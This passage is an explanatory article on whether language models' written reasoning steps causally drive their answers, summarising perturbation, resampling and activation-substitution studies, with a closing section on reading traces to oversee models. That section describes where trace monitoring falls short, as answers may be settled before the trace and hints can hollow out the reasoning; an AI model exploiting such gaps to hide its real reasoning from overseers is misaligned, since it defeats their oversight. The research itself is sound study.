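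A model may be confident in one or more other answers before it reaches the boundary, so the boundary can come after the first candidate answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with such earlier answers were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Some long traces are therefore long because the model changed its answer. Scalena and colleagues left out traces where reasoning had added little confidence, so their results don't show how often reasoning matters in general.

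### Altering the steps

Changing the text of a trace also helps show which parts the answer depends on. Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when the changes came before the commitment boundary and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is biased toward a higher rate for the later changes, because the model could still read the intact working before the boundary.

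Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this problem by testing each step twice. They alter the step's numbers once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers altered as well. Each time, they measure how much the change affects the probability of the original answer:

score = ½ × (size of effect with earlier steps intact + size of effect with earlier steps altered)

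Suppose a recheck repeats a correct result. If the earlier working is intact, altering the recheck lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.94, because the model can use that working instead. If the earlier working has been altered, an intact recheck might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.50. The score is the average of the two effects, ½ × (0.01 + 0.40), or about 0.2, whereas the first test alone would give 0.01 and make the recheck look useless.

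Many steps score close to zero on both tests. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Kimi K2.6. When Zhao, Sun and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B, accuracy largely held up, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Some self-checks also scored low. In one example, the earlier numbers had been altered and a correct check followed, but the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

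In contrast, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Anchors* that planning and backtracking sentences had the most effect. Ordinary calculations had less, because an earlier plan had usually made them predictable. The study used 20 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that included it and compared them with continuations in which the model wrote something different instead. This resampling shows whether a sentence changed the direction of the solution, whereas altering a number shows whether the model uses it later.

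Readers can rarely tell from a sentence's wording whether it affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. In one step, the model wrote that the setup might contain an error and that it would check again, which left its chance of reaching its final answer unchanged. In a later step, it wrote that the coordinates of point A might be wrong, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94% because one coordinate had the wrong sign.

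Language models asked to pick out the important steps did poorly, and training them for the task helped much more on wrong solutions than on right ones.

Du and colleagues also found that thinking mode improved Qwen3-1.7B mostly by producing more traces with a good chance of success from the first step onward. Their share rose from 24% to 61%. They interpret this as problems being effectively solved before the response begins. But they estimated each chance by letting the model finish its reasoning, so a high chance at the first step means that the model usually gets the answer right from there. It may still make mistakes along the way and reliably correct them.

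There is also direct evidence that a model can compute its answer through the steps it writes down. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that require two to six lookups in a list of invented facts. They replaced the model's internal activity at the words stating one intermediate result with activity from a run that had a different result. In 76.9% of cases, the final answer changed to the one the substituted result implied. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure was 54.8% overall, falling from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones. These artificial puzzles require every step, so the figures are probably lower on tasks where a model can guess the answer.

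### What a confirming check adds

How much a successful check should raise a reader's trust depends on how often the same check would have passed a wrong answer:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of right answers it confirms ÷ share of wrong answers it confirms)

The table applies this to two invented checks on an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

| Check | Right answers confirmed | Wrong answers confirmed | Chance of being right afterwards |
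|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same steps | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| Uses a separate method | 98% | 10% | 98% |

Reasoning models' rechecks probably resemble the first row more than the second, since Kang and colleagues found that these checks often confirm wrong answers too. Several confirmations by the same method add even less than the formula suggests, because they tend to repeat the same mistake.

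A check in a reasoning trace can be a good argument whether or not it influenced the model's answer. For example, if a trace shows a solution substituted back into an equation, a reader can redo the substitution and get independent evidence of whether the solution is correct.

### One trace, passage by passage

Bogdan and colleagues print a trace that contains a real correction. The problem asks how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has.

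| Sentences | What the model does | What a reader may conclude | What a reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 11 | Reasons that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits | The first candidate answer is 20 | The model has settled on 20 |
| 12–13 | Decides to recheck by converting to decimal | The next calculation uses a different method, so it could expose a mistake in the first | The model has found a mistake |
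| 14–41 | Gets 419,430 in decimal, then 19 bits | At least one of the two answers is wrong | 19 is right because it came later |
| 42–45 | Notes that 19 and 20 conflict | The text reports a real disagreement | The model is still undecided |
| 46–62 | Checks the decimal value and the conversion to binary | A slip in the arithmetic is less likely | A third method supports 19 |
| 63–66 | Explains that leading zeros don't count | Both methods now give 19, because 6 is 110 in binary and the first digit needs only three bits | This explanation made the model choose 19 |

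In the resampled continuations, the model's chance of ending with the right answer fell between sentences 6 and 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, before the model had calculated anything new. This pattern isn't visible in the text itself. Forcing an immediate answer at sentence 13 also misses the rise, because the model still has to do the conversion. Studies that rely on forced answers can therefore find when an answer becomes available but miss the earlier decision that led to it.

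This trace counts as repaired, but it isn't typical. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, where a single sentence is more likely to change the answer.

### Reading traces to oversee a model

Some developers and safety researchers read traces, or have another model read them, to catch bad reasoning or bad intentions. The evidence suggests that this works better on hard tasks, where the model needs the written steps, than on easy ones, where the model may have settled on an answer well before it appears in the trace.

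A hint in the prompt can also reduce how much the reasoning affects the answer. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 disputes in which most people had blamed the person telling the story. When the prompt suggested that this person was not to blame, the model reached that verdict in 95% of cases, up from 37% without the hint. The share of traces with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 58% to 15%.

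Tests that edit the text can also give an overseer too much confidence. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup puzzles, editing a stated step changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases, about 11 points more often than substituting the model's internal activity did. The gap was largest on the easiest puzzles. An overseer who can run the model could instead resample from suspicious steps, but Du and colleagues needed 50 continuations per step, and a single trace in thinking mode can have more than 1,000 steps.
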